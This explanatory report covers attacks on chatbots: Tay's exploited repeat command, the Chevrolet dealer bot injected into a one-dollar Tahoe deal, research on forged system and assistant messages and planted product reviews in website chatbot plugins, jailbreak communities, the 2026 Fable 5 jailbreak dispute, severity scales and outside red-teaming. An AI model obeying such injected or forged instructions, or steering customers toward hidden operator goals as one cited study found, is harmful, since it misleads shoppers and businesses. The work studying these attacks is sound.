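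The usual explanation is that users taught Tay to be abusive. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* reported that Tay absorbed racist remarks until it began to produce them on its own. MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems lists the case as data poisoning. According to a copy of the entry on PromptRiskDB, users skewed Tay's data towards abusive language, which Tay then repeated unprompted to innocent people.

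Much of the abuse came from a simpler source, Tay's "repeat after me" game, in which it posted whatever the user dictated. BuzzFeed News describes a user who tried to draw Tay into an antisemitic remark. Tay replied that it didn't comment on such issues, and the user then switched to the game. Somebody also gave a picture of Hitler to another feature, which circled a face in a photo and added a caption.

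The blogger Davi Ottenheimer examined tens of thousands of Tay's tweets and concluded that users had almost always dictated the objectionable ones. Ottenheimer's *Repeat After Me* adds that people shared screenshots of only the last message, which hid the dictation. The researcher Russell Thomas found posts about the "repeat after me" command on 4chan, a message board popular with internet trolls, and described them on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016). Thomas inferred from Tay's behaviour that the command was a fixed rule from an open-source chatbot library, which Microsoft should have removed during testing.

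The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) also reported that many of Tay's nastiest tweets copied users' words, but it gave an example that nobody had dictated. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler. In MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016), a reporter recalled teasing Tay about its taste in music and getting a tweet about rape in reply.

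Tay gave both of those replies on launch day, so users had little time to change the model, though how little depends on how quickly Microsoft fed conversations back into it. The replies could equally have come from the public data Microsoft built Tay on. Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* called it unclear how much Tay had "learned" from users, and that still seems right. Users dictated much of the worst abuse, and there is no good public evidence that Tay learned the rest from them.

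Microsoft's statements don't settle whether users gradually taught Tay to give abusive answers or used a command to make it repeat their words. The company first blamed Tay's inappropriate responses on its learning. Peter Lee then wrote for the company, in a passage reproduced by the teaching site Ethics Unwrapped, that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability. Lee admitted a critical oversight "for this specific attack" but didn't name the vulnerability. His wording fits a repeat command better than gradual teaching. Microsoft could have checked by asking the launch and final versions of Tay the same neutral questions. If only the final version gave abusive answers, users had probably taught it.

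The remedy depends on the cause. A developer can delete a repeat command in minutes, but abuse that has entered the training data can affect every user until the developer cleans the data and retrains the model.

### Whether Microsoft could have foreseen it

Lee wrote that Microsoft had built in a lot of filtering, run user studies and stress-tested Tay. According to BuzzFeed News, the company had also released similar bots in China and Japan without comparable trouble, which may have made it overconfident.

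The problem with Tay's repeat command should have been easy to catch, since a tester who dictated a slur would probably have found it on the first try. Fortune (2016) pointed out that SmarterChild, an early chatbot, had also repeated users' statements to keep them talking. The AI expert Azeem Azhar suggested that Tay should have refused to respond to words such as "genocide". Such a filter would have stopped some of the dictated tweets, but not a caption on a photo of Hitler.

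Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, argue more broadly that software which keeps learning from the public always has this sort of vulnerability, so its developers should expect bad behaviour even if they can't predict what form it will take. They had warned in 2008 that not knowing how such software will behave is no excuse. Tay may be a poor example, though, because if its main fault was a fixed command, ordinary testing would have caught it whether or not the software learned.

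Their practical proposal is more persuasive. They argue that staff should have monitored Tay closely for the first 24 hours, so that the public never saw the abuse and the attackers never knew whether they had succeeded. Tay posted an average of 100 tweets a minute. If each tweet took ten seconds to check, 17 people could have approved every one before it appeared, and Microsoft could surely have afforded that for a day.

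Microsoft deleted many of Tay's abusive tweets afterwards and blocked users who had provoked them. On 30 March it accidentally released Tay again. It launched a successor, Zo, in December. The harm was the abuse that people read and the damage to Microsoft's reputation.

### The one-dollar Chevrolet

In December 2023 Chris White, a musician and software engineer in California, was looking at cars on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville. The site's chat window was labeled "powered by ChatGPT". Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) reports that White asked the chatbot for Python code to see how general it was, and it wrote some. White posted screenshots on Mastodon, somebody copied them to X, and other people went to the site to try their own tricks.

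One of them was Chris Bakke, an engineer at X. According to DailyAI's *Chevy dealer’s chatbot tricked into selling car for $1*, Bakke first told the chatbot to agree with everything the customer said and to describe each answer as legally binding. Bakke then asked to buy a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for at most one dollar, and the chatbot accepted.

Another user, Colin Fraser, posed as a manager and told the chatbot what deal to offer. The Decoder reports that the chatbot then cut the price of a 2020 Chevrolet Trax from $18,633 to $17,300 and added extras, including a luxury weekend at a resort. This is arguably more worrying than the one-dollar Tahoe, which no salesperson would honour, because a 7% discount looks like an ordinary sale.

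Both users succeeded by direct prompt injection. Aharon Horwitz, whose company Fullpath had made the chatbot, wrote that users had got it to "repeat after them" a price of one dollar, much as Twitter users had done with Tay. Microsoft could have removed Tay's repeat command, but Fullpath's chatbot had to follow instructions to be useful, so the company could only try to limit which ones it followed.

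Horwitz received an automatic alert about unusual traffic that Sunday, and the team temporarily shut down the chatbot on that dealer's site. Business Insider noted that the one-dollar deal was not legally binding, and Horwitz said that the chatbot had disclosed no confidential data. The dealer got a lot of unwanted attention, and Colombia One reported that Bakke's post had over 20 million views.

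Fullpath's figures changed within days. *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership’s AI Chatbot*, on the car website The Autopian, reported Fullpath's claim that it had blocked all of the more than 3,000 attempts to hack the chat. In *What Really Happened When Fullpath’s ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral*, Horwitz (2023) then separated hundreds of failed hacking attempts from 3,000 attempts to make the chatbot say silly things. He wrote that 99% of the latter had also failed, which, taken literally, means about 30 succeeded. Business Insider saw some of the logs and confirmed that the chatbot often refused.

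Horwitz presented the 99% as a success for the chatbot. But these users could keep trying all day without penalty, and they needed only one funny screenshot to succeed. The figure would be a good result if each attempt came from a different shopper and each failure carried a penalty.

Fullpath had several hundred dealers as customers and had offered the chatbot for about six months. It partly foresaw the problem, since Horwitz mentions "big disclaimers" about prices, but asking for a poem before launch would have shown that the chatbot wasn't limited to cars. Fullpath responded with an update that identifies pranksters and bans them automatically. About a day after the first posts, The Autopian found that the chatbots refused irrelevant questions, although its reporters couldn't confirm that the earlier screenshots were genuine. Fullpath didn't say how many real shoppers the update bans by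 mistake for asking odd questions.

In a later case, a BMW dealer's chatbot called Quinn made a customer, Giacomelli, a mistaken offer for his car, though nobody had manipulated it. Guessing Headlights' *How a BMW Dealer’s Mistake Showed the Pitfalls of AI Chatbots* recounts that the dealer withdrew the offer, proposed about $20,000 instead, and eventually honoured the original deal. Giacomelli argued that companies that replace employees with AI should honour its statements, and The Autopian agrees. The argument is much weaker when a customer has ordered the chatbot to agree to everything.

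### Chatbots on thousands of small websites

Fullpath noticed the prank within about a day because it had logs, alerts and staff. Many small businesses install a chatbot as a plugin, a ready-made website add-on, and have nobody to watch it. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) examined 17 such plugins. The researchers found the plugins on 10,417 websites in a web archive from August 2024, and on 17,474 by April 2025. Some of the sites belonged to universities, local governments and airports. Of 200 sites the researchers checked by hand, 125 had a chatbot that answered.

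The plugins send each conversation to a commercial model and label every message. The owner's instructions are labelled "system", the chatbot's own answers "assistant", and the visitor's messages "user". AI companies train their models to give system messages the most authority, so a visitor who claims to be the manager, as Fraser did, should carry less weight than the real owner. This defence fails if visitors can choose their own label.

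Eight of the 17 plugins, used by about 8,000 of the sites, let visitors forge parts of the conversation. A plugin has to supply the earlier conversation along with each new message. These eight had the visitor's browser send it and didn't check whether the visitor had altered it, so visitors could insert answers that the chatbot had never given. In seven of the eight, they could also add system messages. This is partly an ordinary web security flaw that a programmer can patch, but an attacker would use it to deliver a more powerful prompt injection.

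Kaya and colleagues tested the flaw on 300 randomly chosen live websites that used the most popular plugin. They tried to extract each chatbot's hidden instructions. A plain request worked on 1% of the sites, a forged system message on 56%, and a forged assistant message on 55%. At least one forgery worked on 73% of the sites.

They then built their own chatbot, a sales agent for water bottles, and ran it on 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They gave it either loose instructions, which only told it to act as a helpful sales agent, or strict ones, which also prohibited unrelated tasks. The table shows how often three attacks succeeded, averaged over the models, with ten runs per model in each setting.

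| Attacker's goal | Owner's instructions | Ordinary user message | Forged assistant message | Forged system message (OpenAI only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the hidden instructions | Loose | 28% | 41% | 54% |
| Reveal the hidden instructions | Strict | 0% | 38% | 60% |
| Write code | Loose | 10% | 59% | 98% |
| Write code | Strict | 0% | 38% | 62% |
| Write code | Strict, with a ban on coding | 0% | 15% | 24% |
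| Misuse a notification tool | Loose | 37% | 48% | 30% |
| Misuse a notification tool | Strict | 38% | 67% | 40% |

White's request for Python code belongs in the "write code" rows. Ordinary messages never got past strict instructions in 110 runs, so a few well-chosen sentences from the owner would probably stop most casual pranksters. But the researchers used fairly simple attacks, and someone who kept adapting the wording might do better.

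Strict instructions did nothing to protect the notification tool, which was meant to tell staff when a visitor mentioned certain topics. The attack made it post a link of the attacker's choice to a channel the whole company could see. In April 2025, two months after the most popular plugin introduced tools, the researchers found 144 live chatbots with tools switched on. Of these, 42 had tools that the site's owner had built, and leaked descriptions suggest that such tools can look up orders or help recover passwords.

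Fifteen of the plugins also put innocent visitors at risk, because they could scan the owner's website and take in text written by strangers, such as product reviews. Seven plugins passed such text to the model as system messages. In a random sample of 100 online shops, 13 had chatbots that could recount details from customers' reviews. These shops were exposed, but Kaya and colleagues didn't show that anyone had attacked them.

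The researchers tested their own chatbot by planting a review that told the model to search the web for a rival brand and show the shopper the results. This worked in about 5–10% of runs even when the model had strict instructions and the review was correctly labelled as outside data. Inserting the review in other ways raised the success rate up to fivefold. A business can also manipulate shoppers through its chatbot. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that 14 of 15 models steered customers towards an option the operator had secretly set as the goal.

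In October 2024, Kaya and colleagues warned the makers of the eight plugins about forged messages. By December the maker of the most popular one had moved the conversation history to its own servers. Another maker replied that some customers rely on being able to modify messages, and added a warning to its logs instead. The other six had not fixed the flaw when the paper appeared. By the researchers' counts, the seven unfixed plugins were on about 5,700 websites in April 2025. The makers of the two largest plugins had done nothing about planted reviews.

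A site owner would have had trouble noticing an attack, because none of the eight plugins originally showed forged messages in its dashboard. The lack of reported attacks on these sites is therefore very weak evidence that nobody has tried one.

### Who tries this, and why

White said the motive was curiosity. Thomas found people on 4chan who enjoyed "popping bubbles", Thomas's term for trolling anyone mainstream or proper. The Autopian mentions people who hoped to get ChatGPT for free through the dealer's website. Horwitz said some users "were at it for hours", which suggests they found it fun. Karpus and colleagues ran economic games in which Americans who exploited a cooperative AI felt little guilt. A similar lack of guilt may also have made it easier for people to join in.

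People who get a shop's chatbot to write code may be joking, but they may also be collecting free access to sell. Kaya and colleagues point out that criminals have hijacked companies' AI systems and resold the access. The maker of the most popular plugin now bans coding in its standard instructions, probably because customers had reported abuse. A single request for a Python script looks the same whichever motive is behind it.

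With both Tay and the dealer's chatbot, a few people found a weakness, and many others exploited it once they saw that it worked. The number of attacks on a chatbot in a given week may therefore depend more on publicity than on how many of its users are hostile. Fullpath's figure of 3,000 counts attempts, not people, so 100 people making 30 attempts each could account for all of them.

Some users look for jailbreaks together. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) cites research that identified 131 jailbreak communities on platforms such as Reddit and Discord. Members told the model to adopt an unrestricted persona, put requests inside stories, or claimed that the usual rules didn't apply. The paper also cites a study which found that ordinary persuasion, such as appeals to emotion or authority, made jailbreaks much more successful, and that stronger models could be more susceptible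 than weaker ones. Jailbreaking is an organised hobby for some people, but we can't tell from the number of communities how many people take part or how many of them ever wanted a dangerous answer.

Impersonation and fiction are also popular among people whom researchers invite to attack. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) describes a red-teaming challenge in which participants used them in 696 adversarial dialogues, or 51% of the total. Success rates ranged from 9.4% for disguised or encoded requests to 17.2% for the most successful family of techniques. Some participants succeeded by simply asking. These rates are far above Fullpath's 1%, but a dialogue can contain many attempts, and the two groups faced different systems. A challenge also doesn't measure how many people would attack uninvited.

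*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) covers over 2 million real conversations, most of them from two public collections, LMSYS and WildChat. It examines what it takes to develop a jailbreak, using measures such as the range of vocabulary and how far the text can be compressed. It concludes that there are limits on how complex jailbreaks get, which fits the plain instructions that worked on the dealer's chatbot. However, these measures can't show whether a user was curious or attempting fraud.

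### Why it is hard to count attackers

Anyone counting deliberate attacks has to infer intent from text, and even a low error rate can make the count badly wrong. Suppose 2,000 of 2 million conversations, or one in 1,000, contain a real attempt. A detector that finds 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 1,800 real attempts and nearly 20,000 other conversations, making attacks look more than ten times as common as they are. Mistakes are likely because novelists and game players also ask chatbots to play villains.

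Human reviewers could check the flagged conversations, but they would often have to guess as well. A question about how a poison works may come from a nurse, a crime writer or a poisoner. Somebody who disguises a blocked request in ten different ways is clearly trying to get around the safeguards, but may only want to see whether it can be done.

The people in public collections are also unusual because they typically used a research website or agreed to share their conversations. Someone planning a crime has good reason to avoid both, so these collections probably contain too few criminals and too many hobbyists who like to test models. Their rates therefore don't carry over to everyone who uses a commercial chatbot.

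Evidence on criminals comes mostly from AI companies, some of which publish reports on accounts they have banned. These reports can show that serious misuse happens and how it works. They can't show how common it is, because a company chooses which cases to publish and can only describe those it caught. They also cover a different group from the studies of jailbreaks. A fraudster who wants a polite email to a victim may never need a jailbreak, because the request looks like ordinary office work. Most people who post screenshots of a rude chatbot have probably committed no crime. Pranks are bound to be more visible than crimes because pranksters want an audience, which criminals avoid.

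A company can see much that outsiders can't, including failed attempts, repeated attempts from one account, and what users did after succeeding. It could have independent reviewers read a random sample of all conversations, not only flagged ones, and publish how many contain a clear attempt to get past the safeguards. It could also check whether people stop after one success. A prankster has little reason to continue after getting the screenshot, while someone who uses the same jailbreak for weeks on related requests presumably wants the answers. An anonymous survey of users whose requests were blocked would cost less. Some would lie about their motives, but the rest could explain what they had been trying to do.

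## The jailbreak report that took Claude Fable 5 offline in 2026

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic took the model offline for 19 days. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing that other models didn't already provide, while officials considered it a threat to national security. Developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was.

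Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic says is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations find and fix flaws in important software. Fable 5 was the version for everyone else.

### From the launch to the return

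Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak that week and promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an Anthropic source says that at 1 p.m. on Friday the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

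The models were still up at 5:21 p.m., when Anthropic received an export control order from the Commerce Department. The order barred it from giving any foreign national access without government approval, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

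Talks in Washington stalled the following week. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### Four kinds of request and a safety margin

Anthropic had trained Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests and kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. The jailbreak concerned another safeguard, the safety classifiers. In early July, Anthropic published the four categories that these classifiers are supposed to distinguish.

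| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
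| Benign use | Debugging, repairing known flaws, analysing malware | Allow, apart from false alarms |

"Dual use" means that attackers and defenders need the same thing. A tester hired by a bank to break into its network needs much the same help as a thief, and a classifier usually can't distinguish their requests.

The safety margin is the set of probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose. Suppose a classifier scores each request for danger from 0 to 100, and harmful requests start at 80. If the classifier blocks everything from 80 up, a disguise that lowers a request's score by 15 points lets through harmful requests that would otherwise score up to 94. If it blocks everything from 60 up, the same disguise lets through only requests that would otherwise score below 75, all of them harmless. A disguise that lowers the score by 30 points would still get some harmful requests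 through. The margin also blocks users' harmless requests that score between 60 and 80.

Real jailbreaks don't lower every score by the same amount, so a margin can't guarantee this result. But the margin explains why Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which reach only into the margin, from narrow harmful jailbreaks and universal ones. Anthropic made Fable 5's margin much larger than that of any earlier model and expected complaints about it.

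### What Amazon found

Anthropic and the main news reports agree that Amazon's findings prompted the order. It is less clear how those findings reached the government. In Herrera and Nolan's account, Jassy happened to mention the jailbreak on a call about something else, and White House officials encouraged him to tell Bessent. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon has declined to discuss the details.

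Sources also disagree about whether anyone besides Amazon found a jailbreak. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from a Washington think tank, says researchers at several other companies jailbroke the model. Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. The calls could have been about separate discoveries or only about Amazon's, so the question remains unsettled. AInauten's *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks*, a summary of a WIRED article, says the National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly got past the safeguards too. If so, officials had evidence that Anthropic's public statements don't address.

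On 12 June, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described a demonstration that had identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. On 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

Anthropic called the whole finding routine defensive work, but its published categories put exploit development under high-risk dual use, which Fable 5 should block. A short demonstration that a flaw is real falls far short of a finished attack, and defenders regularly write such demonstrations. Still, "routine" describes the list of vulnerabilities better than the code.

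Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models Anthropic tested on the exploit could reproduce it. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with it. She thought the researchers had obtained the kind of help a model should give defenders.

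No public evidence shows that a criminal used the jailbreak. According to Nolan, Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of using it, but the basis for the suspicion was unclear. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

### The government's case

Officials had good reasons to take Amazon's report seriously. Anthropic had repeatedly said that models of this class were too dangerous for general release, and only the safeguards kept the public from using their dangerous abilities. Amazon, which knew the technology well, was now reporting a way to bypass those safeguards. On the first day, it would have been hard to tell whether the technique worked for one harmless task or many dangerous ones.

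David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's side on X. According to Tom's Hardware, he claimed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the government then acted "reluctantly". Sacks called the fix "a reasonable safety request" in a passage reproduced by the blogger Reece (2026).

Trust between the government and Anthropic was already low before the jailbreak report. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, write that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The NSA was pushing for emergency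 export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

The two sides also disagree about what happened that Friday. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. Anthropic's side says the company had no warning of a national security threat before the 90-minute demand, and that the government hadn't objected when Anthropic told it about the launch beforehand.

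Uncertainty about the jailbreak is a good argument for a short pause. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that there was no real jailbreak but still thinks Anthropic should have taken the model down. A voluntary pause of a day or two would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, time to try the technique on Fable 5 and rival models. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

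The same argument is much weaker for a ban with no end date. The order didn't specify the security concern, and officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible. Export controls were also an odd choice, since they apply to hospitals in allied countries but not to criminals who are American. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

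### What the repair changed

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It published no comparable figure for the original safeguards, so outsiders can't tell how often the jailbreak used to work. The 99% figure covers that technique and may not hold for variations on it. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

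When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. A user who repeats Amazon's requests may therefore get much the same answer from Opus 4.8, unless its safeguards prevent it. The fix would matter more if someone used the technique to look for flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find.

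It is unclear how much the repair changed the government's mind, because Anthropic also promised earlier access for government testers, faster reports of jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. During the dispute, a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that if nobody could make the model impossible to jailbreak, the solution might come down to a better attitude from the company.

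### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, so that the next report would cause less confusion. The July draft uses four scores to rate a jailbreak from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

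| Axis | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
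| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain measures how much the jailbreak helps with hacking, while ease of weaponisation measures how much skill with language models using it requires. A jailbreak can help elite hackers enormously and still be very awkward to use. False leads lower the gain because attackers need expertise of their own to sort real vulnerabilities from imaginary ones.

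The assessor starts with capability gain. If it is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, even if it is public and works every time. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. The assessor may raise that level but can't lower it. They might raise it, for example, because the developer has no quick fix or because the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with other known ones.

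Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a free logging component that a vast number of Java programs use. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. In Anthropic's hypothetical example, a jailbroken model finds the flaw that month, when no other tool can, so the capability gain is large and the assessor goes on to score the other axes. If a jailbroken model finds the flaw today, its output is the same, but the rating falls to CJS-0 because every vulnerability scanner already detects Log4Shell and the capability gain is therefore zero.

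The 2021 case also shows why the level is only a minimum. A technique that found only Log4Shell would score zero for breadth, which would lower its total. But the draft lets assessors raise the level if a technique finds a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, however narrow or unreliable the technique is.

### Is it harmless if other models give the same answer?

According to Anthropic, Amazon's jailbreak provided no capability gain and would therefore be CJS-0. This reasoning is sensible because anyone can download Kimi K2.7 and run it privately. An attacker who wants a list of easy vulnerabilities has little reason to struggle with Fable 5's classifiers on a service that keeps records, so blocking such requests mostly inconveniences defenders.

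However, Anthropic's published comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Weaker models found them too, which shows that these vulnerabilities were easy to find but not that the technique would have failed on harder ones. Anthropic says the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level capabilities. Anthropic may have run broader tests during its two-week review, but it hasn't published any.

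An independent tester could check this with, say, 100 vulnerabilities that have never been made public. Suppose Mythos 5 finds 60 of them, and other widely available models find 35 of those 60. The safeguards are then supposed to hold back the remaining 25. If jailbroken Fable 5 finds 30, all among the 35, the jailbreak provides no gain over the other models. If it finds 40, including five of the 25, the jailbreak has exposed a fifth of what the safeguards were supposed to hold back. A report that demonstrated only three or four easy vulnerabilities would look the same in both cases.

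The tester should also record how many attempts each model needs. Anthropic reports that the other models "could" find the vulnerabilities, but a model that succeeds once in 50 tries is much less useful to an attacker than one that succeeds every time. This difference could count as a gain under the scale's definition, which includes speeding up experts.

### A baseline that moves

A jailbreak's capability gain can fall to zero, even if the jailbreak and the model stay the same, because a rival releases an equally powerful model. Developers can also lower the ratings of future jailbreaks of their own models by releasing other capable models themselves. Five of the eight models that reproduced the exploit were earlier or smaller Claude models.

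Rivals with weak safeguards make this worse. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the safety organisation FAR.AI, reports that an attack that drew harmful cybersecurity information from the model Grok 4.5 cost $24 to develop. Fable 5 resisted attack in the same tests. If jailbroken rivals count as existing tools, other developers may treat any ability as harmless once people can get it from the least protected model.

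Small increases can also add up across releases. If each of five successive models helps attackers 10% more than the last, no single release looks alarming, but the total increase is about 61% (1.1⁵ − 1).

Ordinary software flaws have a rating system too, called CVSS, and Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws lessons from its two decades of use. Log4Shell still has the maximum CVSS score of 10 because the score measures the damage the flaw can do to an unpatched server. Anthropic's scale is based on how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers already have. That is the right measure for deciding whether engineers need to respond immediately, but a government can't use it to judge whether the overall danger from AI is growing.

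Against a fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021, a jailbreak that finds Log4Shell would always look serious, and developers would waste effort blocking information that anyone can get from a free scanner. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from an industry body that Anthropic helped found, called the choice of baseline an open question. Assessors could sensibly report two ratings, one against current tools to decide how urgent the repair is, and one against a fixed date to track the total risk.

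### Developers as their own graders

The developer chooses the score for capability gain and, if its product is popular, has an obvious interest in choosing zero. The floor doesn't prevent this, because it only applies after the developer has chosen the scores. Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, writes from experience in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to outside testers, but dispute the severity of what they find and decide alone when to fix it. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* accuses Anthropic of trying to write the rules for its whole industry, although it agrees that Amazon's jailbreak was minor at most.

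CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on models from several companies, and judge it on four axes. Three roughly match Anthropic's: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works for, how dangerous the released content is, and how easily others can get the method. The fourth, depth, has no direct equivalent. It measures whether the jailbreak works only for a single answer or also through a long conversation or a task that an agent carries out over many steps. Depth matters for hacking because a real attack usually takes many steps.

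Government graders wouldn't be neutral either. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over military use of its models, and an agency that had called for controls before the launch might find it hard to rate the first jailbreak as trivial. Publishing each axis score and the reasons for it, but not the jailbreak technique, would let outsiders check either kind of grader.

### The Frontier Model Forum's first version

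In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released version 1.0 of a shared framework for grading jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft. The framework keeps the draft's four axes under slightly different names and groups them into severity (capability gain and scope) and likelihood (ease of deployment and of discovery). It also keeps the moving baseline, which includes what attackers can buy on the black market.

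Each axis in the Forum's version runs from 0 to 3, whereas Anthropic's draft scored capability gain up to 4. In Anthropic's draft, the top score for gain was for output that matches a human expert's or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if misused. In the Forum's version, it is for a jailbreak that makes the model about as capable of cyberattacks as it would be with no safeguards. This is easier to test, because a developer can run the same tasks on an unprotected copy. But it fits badly with the bottom of the scale, which compares the model with other tools. A jailbreak that removed every safeguard from a weak model could meet the definition of the top score while giving attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other tools.

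To get the top score for scope, a jailbreak must work without redesign in at least two unrelated kinds of cyber activity, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. The Forum also stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, and says the developer should handle it through its usual policies and security procedures. That suits a case like Amazon's, where Anthropic fixed a jailbreak it considered minor.

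Version 1.0 of the framework doesn't settle the argument about self-grading, since the Forum's members build the models it would rate. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks and is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. Until then, the Forum advises against relying on it.

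## Outside tests of chatbot safeguards and the reporting of flaws

Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards only after Anthropic had released the model. To find such weaknesses earlier, developers pay or invite outsiders to attack a model before its release. Others attack released models on their own initiative. Outside testers include government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), private red-teaming companies, nonprofits such as FAR.AI, and hobbyists competing for prize money.

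### How an outside test runs

Testers first need a list of tasks that the model must not help with. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) used 360 forbidden requests about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, nuclear or radiological, and explosive weapons. Half of the requests include an openly harmful purpose. The other half are for technical details that have little legitimate use however the request is worded, and two outside experts rated each of these. A question about how to get a gun in order to shoot a crowd would not qualify for the second half, because it is an ordinary question about getting a gun once the stated purpose is removed. The experts disagreed most about chemistry and explosives, where industry often needs the same knowledge.

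Testers may have the same access as any customer, or much more. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes, versions of the model without some of the guardrails, internal policy guidance, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some protections so that AISI could test the others. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) recommends testing safeguards both individually and together, because individual tests show where each one is weak and combined tests can expose failures that appear only when safeguards interact. Extra access makes safeguards easier for testers to break than for criminals, but it also partly makes up for testers usually having only weeks, while a criminal can keep trying for months.

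Testers then have to judge the answers. A model may open with a refusal and then give instructions, or agree and write nothing useful. Testers with thousands of answers usually use other models to grade them. Timm and colleagues used three automated graders, which scored how fully an answer complied, whether it was relevant, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An answer counted as a break only if it passed all three. Checked against 600 answers the team labelled by hand, the graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of the answers that weren't breaks and missed 23.6% of those that were.

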